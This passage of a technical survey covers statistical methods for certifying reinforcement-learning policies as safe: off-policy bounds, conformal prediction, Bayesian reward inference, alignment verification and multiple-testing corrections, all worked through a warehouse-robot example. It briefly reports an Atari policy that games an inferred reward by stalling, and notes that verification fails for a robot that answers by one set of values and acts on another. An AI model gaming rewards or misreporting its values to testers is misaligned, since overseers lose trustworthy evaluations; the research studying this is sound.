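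Thomas and colleagues instead replace every weighted return above a cutoff c with c. This can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the truncated average is also a lower bound on the true one. If Ȳ is the mean of the truncated values and V their variance, then with probability at least 1−δ,

average return ≥ Ȳ − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)) − √(2V ln(2/δ) / n).

In the mountain car test, the best cutoff was around 100, which makes the middle term about 0.009, compared with about 130,000 without truncation. A cutoff that is too low discards real returns. The evaluator can't choose the cutoff c using the same runs that produce the bound, so Thomas and colleagues use a twentieth of the runs to choose c and the rest to compute the bound.

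They also tested the method on a website-visitor simulator trained on data from a Fortune 50 company. In each run, the policy chooses between two classes of advertisement up to 20 times and earns a point per click. The old policy averaged 0.0765 clicks per run and the new one 0.086. After 2 million logged runs, the lower bound for the new policy was 0.077, just enough to show an improvement. The researchers say such a small guaranteed gain might not justify the cost of switching. With 5 million runs, the bound rose to 0.0803.

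The website had hundreds of thousands of visitors a day, so it generated runs quickly. A warehouse robot that makes 200 rounds a day would need 27 years to log 2 million.

### Bounding the whole distribution

Chandak, Niekum and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation*, extend this approach from the average to the whole return distribution. Their estimate of the share of runs that return x or less is the running total from the five-round table:

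F̂(x) = (1/n) × (sum of the weights of runs that return x or less).

Neither the order-statistic bound for fresh runs nor the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality applies to this estimate, because both rely on every run counting equally. Chandak and colleagues instead pick a few returns in advance. At each of them, F̂ is an average of weighted zeros and ones, so a bound for averages, such as the truncation method, applies. They then join these bounds into a band. The true share never falls as x increases, so an upper limit at one return also holds at every lower return, and a lower limit also holds at every higher one.

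Suppose the warehouse evaluator obtains these upper limits for the new policy, and no round can return less than −100.

| Return | Upper limit on the share of rounds at or below it |
|---|---|
| 40 | 2% |
| 60 | 4% |
| 80 | 30% |

To get lower bounds on the policy's performance, the evaluator imagines the worst distribution that fits inside the band. In it, 2 percent of rounds return −100, another 2 percent return just over 40, 26 percent just over 60, and the remaining 70 percent just over 80. This distribution has a 5 percent quantile of 60, an average of 70.4 and a 5 percent tail average of

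(2 × (−100) + 2 × 40 + 1 × 60) / 5 = −12.

With a threshold of 60, the policy passes on the average and the quantile but fails on the tail average. All three bounds hold simultaneously at the chosen confidence level because they come from the same band.

To build the band, the evaluator divides the permitted error δ among the chosen returns. With three returns and 95 percent confidence overall, each limit needs about 98.3 percent confidence. An operator who only needs to know whether the 5 percent quantile exceeds 60 doesn't need a band and can use the whole permitted error δ for one limit at 60.

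Chandak and colleagues tested the method on a simulator for treating type 1 diabetes, a recommendation system and a grid world in which the agent sees only part of its surroundings. They repeated each test 30 times at 95 percent confidence. The estimates closely tracked the true distribution, average, variance, quantile and tail average. The new bounds on the average were competitive with those of the truncation method, and the bounds on the variance often needed a tenth of the data required by an earlier specialised method. Bounds on the tail average took more runs to tighten than bounds on the median, which is a drawback for safety testing.

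Bootstrapping, which resamples the logged runs many times to see how much the estimate varies, produced much narrower intervals. These intervals don't have guaranteed coverage, so an evaluator who uses them has no guaranteed limit on the rate of false acceptance.

### Known probabilities, overlap and long runs

Chandak and colleagues state three limitations of importance weighting in general. The evaluator must know the probability with which the old policy chose each recorded action, which a computer program can log but a human dispatcher can't. If the evaluator estimates these probabilities from the log, the results are still reasonable in large samples, but the confidence guarantee no longer holds. Even an unlimited log could give the wrong answer if the dispatcher took the long route whenever the aisle looked crowded and nobody recorded the crowding.

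The old policy must also have had a reasonable chance of doing whatever the new one might do. If the old robot never used a certain ramp, the log contains no rounds on the ramp. The estimated share of bad rounds then leaves out any accidents there, so it may be too low. The estimated share of good rounds is also too low, but this error makes the new policy look less safe than it is. Thomas and colleagues prove that their lower bound on the average return remains valid when the overlap between the policies is incomplete. An evaluator who doubts the overlap should therefore compute a lower bound on the share of good rounds instead of an upper bound on the share of bad ones. The lower bound also remains valid under truncation.

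The third limitation is that the variance of the weights grows exponentially with the length of the run. Suppose the old policy chooses between two actions with equal probability at every step, and the new policy always takes the first. The ratio at each step is 2 if the old policy took the first action and 0 otherwise. After 10 steps, on average one run in 1,024 has a weight of 1,024 and the rest have a weight of 0. A log of 1,000 runs has a 38 percent chance of containing no usable run.

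The problem is milder if the new policy is closer to the old one. The table gives the average squared weight, which is one more than the variance.

| How often the new policy takes the first action | 2 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.08 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 80% | 1.85 | 22 | 469 |
| 100% | 4 | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |

A small change of policy can be tested even over 20 steps, but a complete change is practically untestable after 10. Chandak and colleagues note that this growth in difficulty with the number of steps may be unavoidable when the future depends on more than the current state and action.

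### Coverage for the log in hand

Researchers have also adapted conformal prediction, which sets limits on the next return, to logged data. Much of this work concerns contextual bandits, in which a run consists of a single decision, such as choosing a treatment for one patient. *Conformal Off-policy Prediction* (Zhang, Shi and Luo, 2022) makes the standard assumptions that the chosen treatment would always have given that patient the recorded outcome, that no unrecorded factor influenced both the choice and the outcome, and that every treatment had a probability safely above zero of being chosen. The method draws an imaginary action for each record and keeps the record if the real action matches. This works for a choice between two drugs but not for a continuous dose, because the imaginary dose would almost never match the real one.

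Wan, Li and Wu (2025) object in *PAC Off-Policy Prediction in Contextual Bandits* that the coverage of such intervals holds only on average over the datasets that might have been collected. Prediction limits from fresh runs have the same weakness, but it matters more here, because the evaluator often can't collect a second log.

Wan and colleagues solve both problems by thinning the log.

1. Find b, the largest possible weight.
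2. Keep each record with probability equal to its weight divided by b.
3. Treat the surviving records as if the new policy had produced them, because they have exactly the same distribution.
4. Use one part of them to fit a prediction model and the rest to set its margin, with the binomial rank rule in place of the ordinary conformal rank.

The resulting interval has at least the required coverage for a share 1−δ of logs. This guarantee assumes that b is finite and that the evaluator knows the old policy. If the evaluator must estimate that policy, the coverage may fall short by an amount that depends on the error in the weights.

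In simulations with 2,000 records and a target of 80 percent coverage, an earlier method that has to model the reward distribution missed the target when the model had the wrong shape. Thinning with the ordinary conformal rank reached 80 percent on average but fell short for about half of the logs, much like the new method with δ set to 50 percent. Lowering δ made shortfalls rarer and the intervals longer, but the intervals were not excessively long even with δ at 1 percent.

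Wan and colleagues cover only single decisions, but the thinning step also works for whole runs if their weights are known, and the simple quantile test can then be used on the runs it keeps. In the two-route example, b is 2.56, so thinning keeps about 39 percent of logged rounds. The warehouse operator would need about 151 logged rounds on average for the shortest test, which uses 59 rounds, and about 463 for the test that uses 181. By comparison, if 99 percent of the new policy's rounds are good, the bound of Thomas and colleagues needs about 5,000 logged rounds to show that at least 95 percent are. With a ratio of up to 2 at each of ten steps, however, b is 1,024, and even the 59-round test would need about 60,000 logged rounds.

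### Returns that the log never shows in full

A robot that works without a natural stopping point has no complete runs to weight. Gan and colleagues handle this case by cutting the log into segments of k steps. They add up the discounted rewards in a segment and complete the total with a random draw from a learned model of future returns:

pseudo-return = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(k−1) r_k + γ^k × (a draw from the model at the state reached).

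The weight now contains only k action ratios and a correction for where the segment starts. If each ratio is at most 2, the ratios for three steps multiply to at most 8. Gan and colleagues sample segments in proportion to their weights, measure how far each pseudo-return is from its predicted value, and use these errors to set the width of the interval. They repeat the sampling 50 times and combine the intervals so that the result depends less on any single draw.

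The resulting guarantee is weaker. As the dataset grows, coverage is at least the chosen level minus two error terms, one for mistakes in the weights and one for mistakes in the return model. The second term shrinks with the square root of γ^k, where γ is the discount factor and k is the number of steps. With a discount factor of 0.8, going from one step to five reduces it by about a third, but more steps make the weights harder to estimate and the intervals longer. The theory assumes that the old policy gave every action a probability safely above zero. It also assumes that returns have a bounded density, so no single return value can have positive probability.

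In tests with a 90 percent target, coverage was close to 90 percent, while intervals taken directly from the learned return model had coverage below the target. But the new policies differed only slightly from the old ones. In the simplest test, the ratio of action probabilities never exceeded 1.5. The results therefore show that the method can correct a poor return model, but not that it works for a large change of policy.

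### Using a safe policy to limit a new one

If the log is too thin to approve the new policy outright, the operator may still be able to move part of the way towards it. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, start from a policy already known to be safe and limit how much more likely any action can become. For each action, the mixed policy uses a probability proportional to

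min(π_new(a|s), cap × π_safe(a|s)).

A very low cap gives the safe policy, and a very high one gives the new policy. Suppose the robot now picks one route per round. The short route leads to a bad round 20 percent of the time, and the long route 1 percent. The safe policy takes the short route in 5 percent of rounds, and the new policy, trained for speed, takes it in 60 percent.

| Cap | Rounds on the short route | Bad rounds |
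|---|---|---|
| Lowest (safe policy) | 5% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 11% | 3.1% |
| 2 | 20% | 4.8% |
| 4 | 33% | 7.3% |
| None (new policy) | 60% | 12.4% |

The operator doesn't know the values in the last column but can estimate them by weighting the safe policy's rounds. To allow for the limited data, Prinster and colleagues add an imaginary bad round with the largest possible weight. They start at the lowest cap, raise it step by step, and stop at the last cap before the estimate first exceeds the limit. Choosing the highest cap that seems safe out of all of them would favour caps whose estimates are too low by luck.

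With a 5 percent limit and 1,000 typical rounds in the log, the adjusted estimate at a cap of 2 is 5.2 percent, so the robot has to stay slightly closer to the safe policy. With 2,000 rounds, the estimate is 4.99 percent, so the robot can use the cap of 2.

Prinster and colleagues prove that the average loss of the chosen policy is at most

α + max(α, B − α) × ε,

where α is the limit, B is the largest possible loss, and ε measures how much the chosen cap changes, in relative terms, when one record is replaced by another. If the loss is 1 for a bad round and 0 for a good one, the average loss is simply the chance of a bad round. With α at 5 percent, an ε of 0.01 would add nearly one percentage point.

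The proof assumes that the starting policy meets the limit, that losses are bounded, and that all the policies can take the same actions. It also requires exact weights, which take too much computation, so in practice the researchers approximate them. The guarantee applies only while the situations the agent meets stay the same. It is also an average over possible logs, so it doesn't give operators 95 percent confidence in the policy chosen from the particular log they have.

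In one experiment, a learner chose which records to add to its training data, and some records were off limits. The method kept violations at the 20 percent target on three datasets. In another experiment, a small language model proposed sequences for an artificial problem that imitates the design of biological molecules. Without control, the share of unusable sequences rose above 80 percent. Limits above 60 percent on this share gave slightly better designs than no control, because the model wasted fewer attempts. A safety test might require a much lower limit, of 5 percent or less.

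### Limiting harm to individuals

A policy with a low rate of bad outcomes can still harm people who would have done well without treatment. *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Jin and Egami, 2026) limits the probability that a policy treats someone whom the treatment would make worse off. It considers outcomes that are either good or bad, so a person is harmed if the outcome is bad with the treatment and would have been good without it. Anyone harmed has a bad outcome, so a policy with fewer than 5 percent bad outcomes harms fewer than 5 percent of people. The reverse isn't true, because many bad outcomes would have happened without the treatment.

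Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person. Jin and Egami therefore flag everyone who might be a case of harm: treated people with a bad outcome and untreated people with a good one. For each kind of person, they use whichever of the two groups is expected to produce fewer false alarms. A model then ranks people by how favourable treatment looks for them, and a new person gets the score

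p = (1 + flagged people who looked at least as favourable) / (1 + all people used for calibration).

The policy treats the person if p is at most the limit. With 1,000 people for calibration and a limit of 2.5 percent, it treats the new person if no more than 24 flagged people look at least as favourable.

In a randomised experiment with known assignment probabilities, this keeps the harm rate within the limit for any sample size, even with a poor model, although a poor model leads to fewer useful treatments. The guarantee assumes that new people come from the same population and that one person's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome. Like DEPLOY-RL's guarantee, it counts harm as a share of everyone, not of those treated, so treating a random 2.5 percent of people would satisfy it even if all of them were harmed.

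Jin and Egami applied the method to an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to talk people out of a conspiracy theory. An outcome counted as good if the person's final belief score was below 50, and the harm limit was 2.5 percent.

| Policy | People treated, out of 667 | Estimated harm rate | Good outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 667 | 3.9% | 27.4% |
| Maximise good outcomes within the limit | 605 | 2.5% | 25.4% |
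| Maximise treatments within the limit | 615 | 2.1% | 25.0% |
| Treat no one | 0 | 0% | 10.0% |

The limit had little effect here, since more than 90 percent of people still got the treatment. But the harm figures are cautious upper estimates, with standard errors of about one percentage point. The figure for treating everyone is only about 1.3 standard errors above the limit, so the data don't clearly show that treating everyone would have exceeded it.

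For records from ordinary practice, where nobody assigned treatments at random, the guarantee holds only approximately and in large samples. It also requires that no unrecorded factor influenced both treatment and outcome, and that at least one of two models is correct: the model of who got treated or the model of the outcomes. When Jin and Egami made both models wrong in a simulation, the harm rate could exceed its 5 percent limit, but only moderately.

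## Judging a policy when the reward or the dynamics are uncertain

So far, the warehouse operator has known how to score a round. A robot that learns by watching experienced staff is given no scoring rule. It has to infer what the staff care about from their behaviour, and several rules may fit. Suppose the staff usually drove around the busy aisle. They may think that passing close to people is very bad, or they may consider it a minor nuisance and have avoided the aisle because it was slow. The evaluator gives the minor-nuisance rule a probability of 90 percent and calculates the average return of two policies under each rule.

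| Policy | Close passes cost little (90%) | Close passes cost a lot (10%) | Average over the rules | 5 percent quantile over the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 85 | 30 | 79.5 | 30 |
| Careful | 75 | 72 | 74.7 | 72 |

The fast policy has the higher average, but only the careful policy has a quantile above the threshold of 60. This quantile is taken over scoring rules rather than rounds, so it covers the risk that the operator has misunderstood the staff, but not the risk of an unlucky round. The careful policy could average 75 under the more likely rule and still have bad rounds far more than 5 percent of the time.

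An operator who worries about both problems can compute the 5 percent quantile of returns under each scoring rule, then take a low quantile of those results. Brown and Niekum point out that their method works with any measure that depends only on the policy and the reward function. Pooling all rounds under all rules into one distribution would hide the difference between a policy that has 10 percent bad rounds under every rule and one that has only bad rounds under a rule with a probability of 10 percent. The difference matters because more demonstrations might show whether the second policy is a disaster, but would not make the first one safer.

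### From demonstrations to a quantile

Researchers call the task of inferring a reward function from behaviour inverse reinforcement learning. Brown and Niekum's method has five steps.

1. Describe each state by a list of features, such as the robot's distance from people, and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them. Scale the weights so that their absolute values add up to 1. Otherwise, doubling every weight would double a policy's loss without changing which behaviour is best.
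2. Assume that the demonstrator prefers better actions but sometimes errs. The probability of choosing action a in state s is proportional to exp(c × Q(s,a)), where Q is the average return from taking that action and acting optimally afterwards.
3. Start with a uniform prior, which treats all weights as equally likely, and update it on the demonstrations. The result is a posterior distribution over reward functions. Draw samples from it by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that visits weights in proportion to their posterior probability.
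4. For each sampled reward function, compute the policy's loss, which is the average return of the best possible policy minus that of the policy under test.
5. Sort the losses and compute an upper confidence bound on the chosen quantile, with the same order-statistic calculation as for trial runs.

The number c measures how reliable the demonstrator is. The demonstrator chooses at random when c is zero. If one action is worth 0.1 more than the only alternative, the demonstrator picks it 73 percent of the time when c is 10 and 99.3 percent of the time when c is 50.

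The method uses two percentages, both set to 95 in the main experiments. The risk level specifies which quantile of the losses to bound, and the confidence level specifies how sure the bound must be, given a limited number of samples. Brown and Niekum's settings for the random walk leave about 495 sampled reward functions. A plain estimate of the 95 percent quantile is the 471st smallest loss, and the 95 percent confidence bound is the 478th. With 100,000 independent samples, the two ranks would be 95,000 and 95,113, which are practically the same quantile.

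The confidence level therefore covers only the error from limited computing, which the operator can shrink by running the computer longer. In the test with trial runs, the confidence level covers the shortage of evidence about the policy. Here that shortage is in the posterior, and more computing does not reduce it.

Brown and Niekum tested the method on 200 random grid worlds in which the penalty for crossing each type of terrain was unknown. They compared it with an older bound by Syed and Schapire, which doesn't use a posterior.

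| Average upper bound on the loss | 1 demonstration | 5 demonstrations | 9 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 percent quantile over rewards | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Syed and Schapire | 142.59 | 63.77 | 47.53 |

No policy in these worlds can lose more than 10, so the older bound is useless here. It would need 23,146 demonstrations to fall to 0.94. The quantile bound was at or above the true loss in 98 percent of trials. The test was favourable, though, because the researchers drew the true weights from the same uniform distribution as the prior. The result confirms that the calculation works when the prior is right, but real people's preferences may not follow a uniform distribution.

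A second experiment shows why the method uses a quantile instead of the worst case. Brown and Niekum used a single demonstration of safe driving to judge three policies for a simulated car.

| Policy | Collisions | Quantile bound on the loss | Worst-case bound on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids other cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 0.85 | 5.51 |
| Ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.09 | 1.93 |
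| Tries to hit other cars | 42.75 | 2.44 | 4.11 |

The worst-case bound considers every possible reward function, however badly it fits the demonstration. For the safe policy, the worst reward function depends only on which lane the car is in, since the demonstrator changed lanes at random and the policy stays on the right. The worst-case bound therefore ranks the safe policy last, while the quantile bound ranks all three policies correctly.

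### Good averages and bad quantiles in Atari games

The method has to find the best policy for every reward function that the random walk considers. For a video game, that would take more than ten hours per reward function. Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences*, avoid this by using rankings. They took 12 recorded games and told the system which of each pair was better, but not the scores. If a reward function gives two games total rewards of A and B, the probability that someone prefers the first is

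exp(βA) / [exp(βA) + exp(βB)],

where β expresses how reliable the rankings are. A neural network turns the screen into 65 features, and only their weights vary from sample to sample. A laptop can then draw 100,000 reward functions in about five minutes. To judge a policy, the researchers run it 30 times, average its feature totals, and multiply them by each set of weights.

The table gives their results for the racing game Enduro. Policies A to D learned from the real score, each for longer than the one before. The last two learned from the inferred rewards, one from the average of the sampled reward functions and the other from the most probable one.

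| Policy | Average over rewards | 5 percent quantile over rewards | True average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −12.0 | −163.0 | 7.7 |
| B | −12.9 | −163.9 | 25.8 |
| C | 35.3 | −127.9 | 149.2 |
| D | 56.7 | −132.8 | 215.6 |
| Trained on the average reward | 164.1 | −156.0 | 450.1 |
| Trained on the most probable reward | 208.6 | −176.5 | 569.7 |

Policy C has a decent average but a very low quantile. Ordering the six policies by average is almost correct, but ordering them by quantile puts the best one last. A rule that required a quantile above zero would reject all six. This happens because the rankings are consistent with several definitions of good driving, and even the best policy scores badly under some of them. An operator would need more evidence about the reward to correct this false rejection.

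A threshold of zero is also rather arbitrary, because rankings fix neither the unit nor the zero point of a reward. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, trained the features on several extra tasks and required the worst demonstration to have a return of at least zero. In their Enduro results, policy C has a quantile of +135.8. Its true score was about the same as before, so the result of a test against zero would have changed because of choices unrelated to the policy. It is safer to use these quantiles to compare policies under one model than to compare a policy with a fixed threshold.

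Sometimes a policy would pass a test based on its average return but fail one based on a low quantile. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. The 2019 experiments included a policy that never releases the ball, so it scores nothing but stays in the game until the emulator times out. The inferred rewards tended to favour long games, and this policy's average return was 6,256, about three times that of the best real player. Its 5 percent quantile was −134.9, far below the −1.7 of the weakest real player.

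### Deciding when there are enough demonstrations

A robot that can bound its own loss can also tell its teacher when to stop. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2024), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, first deal with the problem of units by dividing the loss by that of a policy that acts at random:

normalised loss = (V_best − V_robot) / (V_best − V_random),

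where each V is an average return. A value of 0 means that the robot does as well as possible, and 1 means that it does no better than chance. After each demonstration, the robot updates its posterior and computes a 95 percent confidence bound on the 95 percent quantile of this loss. It asks for more demonstrations until the bound is at or below a threshold chosen by the user.

Trinh and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5 in a grid world, a driving game, a moon-landing task and a task where a robot is guided around lava. They compared the method with two simpler stopping rules. One stops when the learned policy hasn't changed for several demonstrations, and the other stops when the policy agrees with demonstrations held back for checking.

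They scored each method by

F1 = TP / [TP + ½(FP + FN)],

where TP counts correct announcements that the demonstrations suffice, FP counts false acceptances and FN counts false rejections. In the grid world and the driving game, the quantile method scored close to 1.00 at every threshold, with at least 25 percent fewer demonstrations than the held-back set needed. Waiting for the policy to settle took slightly fewer demonstrations in these two tasks, but its F1 scores were much lower. A policy can stop changing merely because the last few demonstrations were alike.

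F1 treats false acceptances and false rejections as equally bad, which a safety evaluator would not. A method with 95 correct announcements and ten false acceptances scores 0.95, the same as one with 95 correct announcements and ten false rejections. Trinh and colleagues report false acceptances separately when they add poor demonstrations. The false acceptance rate stays below 5 percent until about 20 percent of the demonstrations are suboptimal.

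A user who already has a safe policy can instead require a given percentage improvement over it. The robot then needs a lower bound on how much its own policy improves on the user's. In the grid world and the driving game, F1 fell from 1.00 when users required a 20 percent improvement to 0.95 when they required 60 percent. Trinh and colleagues attribute the fall to false rejections, since a cautious lower bound often underestimates how good the policy is.

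In a study with 11 people, the quantile method needed demonstrations in 22 percent of states in the grid world and 25 percent in the driving game, compared with 45 to 69 percent for the other methods. Participants rated its policies slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. Their demonstrations were suboptimal 14 percent of the time in the grid world and 8 percent in the driving game. Both rates are within the range where the simulations had few false acceptances.

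Older bounds require far more demonstrations than the quantile method. At 95 percent confidence and a threshold of 0.1, a bound by Abbeel and Ng requires about 1.6 million demonstrations, and Syed and Schapire's requires about 3.7 million. Those bounds are loose, but they assume less. They hold for every reward that is a weighted sum of the features, whereas the quantile method relies on a prior and a model of human error to discount most of those rewards.

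The robot can save more effort by choosing where to ask for help. Someone who places a vase in the middle of a table may want it there, anywhere on the table, or next to a particular cup. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2018) has the robot compute the loss quantile separately for each state and request a demonstration where it is highest. The robot stops asking when the highest quantile falls below a threshold. In one grid world, the robot could not avoid blue cells from any state along the right edge. A rival method kept requesting demonstrations there because the demonstrator's choice of action was uncertain. The quantile method requested them at yellow cells, where a demonstration could change the robot's return. When Trinh and colleagues let their robot choose its questions in this way, it needed about 13 percent fewer states.

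### Value alignment verification

A buyer may want to test a robot that someone else has trained, without inferring its reward function from scratch. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, compare such a test to a driving test, with a short list of questions that works for any robot. They call a policy ε-aligned with a person if, from every state, its loss under that person's reward function is at most ε. The problem is to find the shortest test for which

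- a policy that is not ε-aligned passes with probability at most δ_fpr, and
- a policy that is ε-aligned fails with probability at most δ_fnr.

These are separate limits on false acceptance and false rejection.

Suppose the warehouse scoring rule has two features, with 10 points for each box delivered and −50 for each close pass. Only two decisions matter. At the dock, the robot can fetch a box or stay idle. At the aisle, the short route brings in one more box but causes one close pass. The operator wants the robot to fetch boxes and take the long route. It will do both if its own weights satisfy two inequalities:

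- weight of a box > 0
- weight of a box + weight of a close pass < 0.

A robot with weights of 1 and −2 passes the test, although its weights differ from the operator's. A robot with weights of 1 and −0.5 fails because it would accept a close pass in exchange for a box. The inequalities have to be strict because a robot with two zero weights would be indifferent between all outcomes and might choose any action.

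Brown and colleagues generalise this to any number of states and features. For every state, they compare the best action under the person's reward with each worse one. Each difference in expected feature totals gives an inequality for the robot's weights, and they discard the redundant inequalities. They prove that a tester can use this method to establish exact alignment (ε = 0 with no false acceptances) by asking for any one of four things: the robot's weights, its rewards in enough states to work out the weights, the values it assigns to states and actions, or its preferences between pairs of runs. On a small island map, two preference questions were enough.

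Watching the robot's actions is not enough for exact verification, because a robot that takes the right action now may have a small chance of taking a different one the next time it reaches the same state. Brown and colleagues offer rules of thumb for choosing informative states when testers can only observe actions, and the best of these was nearly perfect in random grid worlds.

A second theorem shows that two specially built test environments are enough to determine ε-alignment in every environment with the same states and reward function. But the tester must be able to build arbitrary environments and read the robot's whole policy in each, so the result is mainly of theoretical interest.

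All the proofs assume a rational agent, meaning one that always picks the best action under some reward function of its own. This assumption connects a robot's answers to its behaviour. A neural network that has only roughly learned its task doesn't satisfy the assumption, and neither does a robot that answers according to one set of values and acts on another. The proof for the four kinds of question also assumes that the person's and the robot's reward functions are both weighted sums of the same features.

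In a driving simulator, Brown and colleagues had to infer the person's reward from preferences. With simulated people, the best tests classified every robot correctly, one of them with only six questions. In a pilot with real people's preferences, the test was 72 percent accurate. Even a perfect result would not show that a robot meets the warehouse limit of 5 percent bad rounds, because alignment in this sense concerns the average return from each state.

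### When the dynamics are uncertain

The scoring rule may be clear while the environment is not. An evaluator who can't run the new policy could use old logs to estimate how likely each action is to lead to each next state, and then calculate the policy's average return from this model. With limited data, many models fit. The percentile criterion looks for the policy π with the highest y that satisfies

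P(average return of π under the true model ≥ y) > 1 − δ,

where the probability is over the models that might be true, given the data. With δ at 5 percent, y is the 5 percent quantile of the average return over models. Like the quantile over rewards, it ignores how much individual runs vary.

This problem is hard to solve directly, so a common shortcut is to use a robust decision process. The evaluator builds a set of models, called a Bayesian credible region, that contains the true model with probability 1−δ, then picks the policy with the highest worst-case return across the set. This shortcut is valid, but Lobo, Zick and colleagues (2024) argue in *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that such sets are often unnecessarily large and lead to overly cautious policies.

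Suppose the warehouse robot crosses ten aisles per round and loses some points in each. The operator has used old logs to estimate the average loss in each aisle, with a standard error of 2 points. The best estimate of the average return is 80. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the estimated total loss has a standard error of 6.3 points, and the 5 percent quantile of the average return is 69.6.

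A 95 percent credible region has to contain all ten true losses at once. The standard region is an ellipsoid around the estimates. In its worst model, every aisle is 2.7 points worse than estimated, and the average return is 52.9. The robot would then miss the threshold of 60, although the probability that its average return is below 60 is only about 0.08 percent. The region is so large because it also has to cover combinations of errors that cancel out and hardly affect the return.

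The gap grows with the number of unknowns. In a poster on this work, *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline RL*, Lobo and colleagues compare credible regions with the smaller sets that a quantile needs. For large samples, the ratio of their sizes is at least

√(χ² quantile for S states) / (normal quantile),

with both quantiles at the same level. At 95 percent, this is about 2.6 for ten states and 6.8 for 100.

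Their alternative skips the step of constructing a set of models. For each state and action, it takes a low quantile, over the possible models, of the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. It then picks the action with the highest quantile and repeats both steps until the values settle. This gives a lower bound on the percentile criterion, so the method is still conservative. For an overall confidence of 1−δ, the analysis uses a quantile level of δ divided by twice the number of state–action pairs. With 100 states and five actions, a δ of 5 percent gives a quantile level of 0.005 percent for each pair.

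### When the posterior leaves out the true reward

Updating a posterior only moves probability among the reward functions that the prior includes. Suppose warehouse staff slow down for boxes marked fragile, but the robot's feature list has no entry for fragility. None of the sampled reward functions then penalises rough handling of fragile boxes. More demonstrations will narrow the posterior, and the loss quantile may become very small even though the robot keeps breaking things. Raising the risk level from 95 to 99.9 percent wouldn't help, because the reward functions in the tail don't penalise rough handling of those boxes either.

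The 2020 Atari experiments by Brown and colleagues contain two clear failures. For each game, the table compares a capable policy with one that does nothing. The last column gives the quantile after the researchers added one or two newly ranked runs and recomputed the posterior.

| Game | Policy | True average score | 5 percent quantile before | 5 percent quantile after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | Trained on the real score | 887.6 | 25.3 | 1.5 |
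| Seaquest | Does nothing | 0 | 842.5 | −578.2 |
| Breakout | Trained on the most probable reward | 401.0 | −370.2 | 289.1 |
| Breakout | Does nothing | 0 | 1.0 | −13.5 |

In Seaquest, an evaluator would have accepted a useless policy with great confidence. None of the original demonstrations showed a player surviving for a very long time without playing, so the rankings gave no evidence against treating survival as good. In Breakout, the best policy was rejected based on its quantile, probably because it reached bricks that no demonstrator had hit. The do-nothing policy, whose quantile had shown it to be bad in 2019, now had a higher quantile than the best policy.

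A similar bias appeared when one of the researchers played Space Invaders in different styles. Hiding behind a barrier without firing earned no points but had a quantile of 39.0. Shooting only every other column of aliens scored 315 points and had a quantile of 25.9. When the researchers compared only the first 600 steps of each game, shooting ranked slightly higher.

The model of human error can be wrong too. Brown and Niekum made the demonstrator in their grid worlds act at random 20 percent of the time. With c at 50, the bounds were often below the true loss, because the method treated random moves as deliberate. Values of c above 1 and up to 10 gave accurate bounds that were still tighter than the worst case. An evaluator who doesn't know how careful the demonstrators were should therefore choose a low c and accept a looser bound.

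Brown and colleagues note that the safety of their bounds depends on three assumptions: good features, accurate rankings and a random walk that explores the posterior quickly. Based on the table, an evaluator could check the features with little effort. The evaluator runs the candidate policy, asks a person to rank the result among the demonstrations, and recomputes the quantile. If the quantile changes a lot, the posterior was not ready for use. The check fails if the behaviour that matters doesn't occur in the runs the person watches, or if no feature can represent it.

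An operator who can safely run the policy can test it without a posterior. Experienced staff can watch 59 independent rounds and judge each one good or bad, and the operator can then apply the binomial test to their verdicts. The staff would notice the broken glass even though it was not on the feature list.

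## Testing many candidates, or testing repeatedly

A 5 percent limit on false acceptance covers one test of one policy. Suppose the warehouse operator has 20 candidate policies, saved at different stages of training, and each has exactly 5 percent bad runs, just enough to make it unsafe. If each has a 5 percent chance of passing and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

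1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64 percent.

An engineer who retrains a rejected policy and tests each new version on fresh runs has the same problem as one who tests many candidates at once. After 14 unsafe versions, at least one is more likely than not to have passed.

The error comes from choosing a policy because it passed. If 20 buyers each tested one robot, each buyer's 5 percent limit would still be correct for that buyer's robot.

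### Correcting for the number of candidates

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of candidates. With 20 candidates, each test may pass an unsafe policy at most 0.25 percent of the time, which raises the minimum number of flawless runs per candidate from 59 to 117. The correction works even if the tests are not independent, because the chance of at least one error is never more than the sum of the separate chances.

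| Candidates | Permitted error per test | Flawless runs needed per candidate | Chance that a policy with 1% bad runs passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 59 | 55% |
| 20 | 0.25% | 117 | 31% |
| 200 | 0.025% | 162 | 20% |
| 2,000 | 0.0025% | 207 | 12% |

Ten times as many candidates add only 45 runs to each test, but safe policies fail more and more often.

Vincent and colleagues studied an evaluator who computes a bound for each of m policies and picks the policy with the best one. They prove that confidence in the chosen bound can fall from 1−δ to (1−δ)^m. The worst case is when all the policies are equally good, so the best bound is best only by luck. If one policy is so much better that its returns never overlap with the others', confidence stays at 1−δ. The evaluator can't assume this, so each bound is allowed an error probability of 1 − (1−δ)^(1/m), the Šidák correction. This is slightly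 less strict than Bonferroni, although for 20 warehouse policies both require 117 runs. An evaluator who starts every policy from the same set of random conditions has to use Bonferroni, because the policies' results are then no longer independent.

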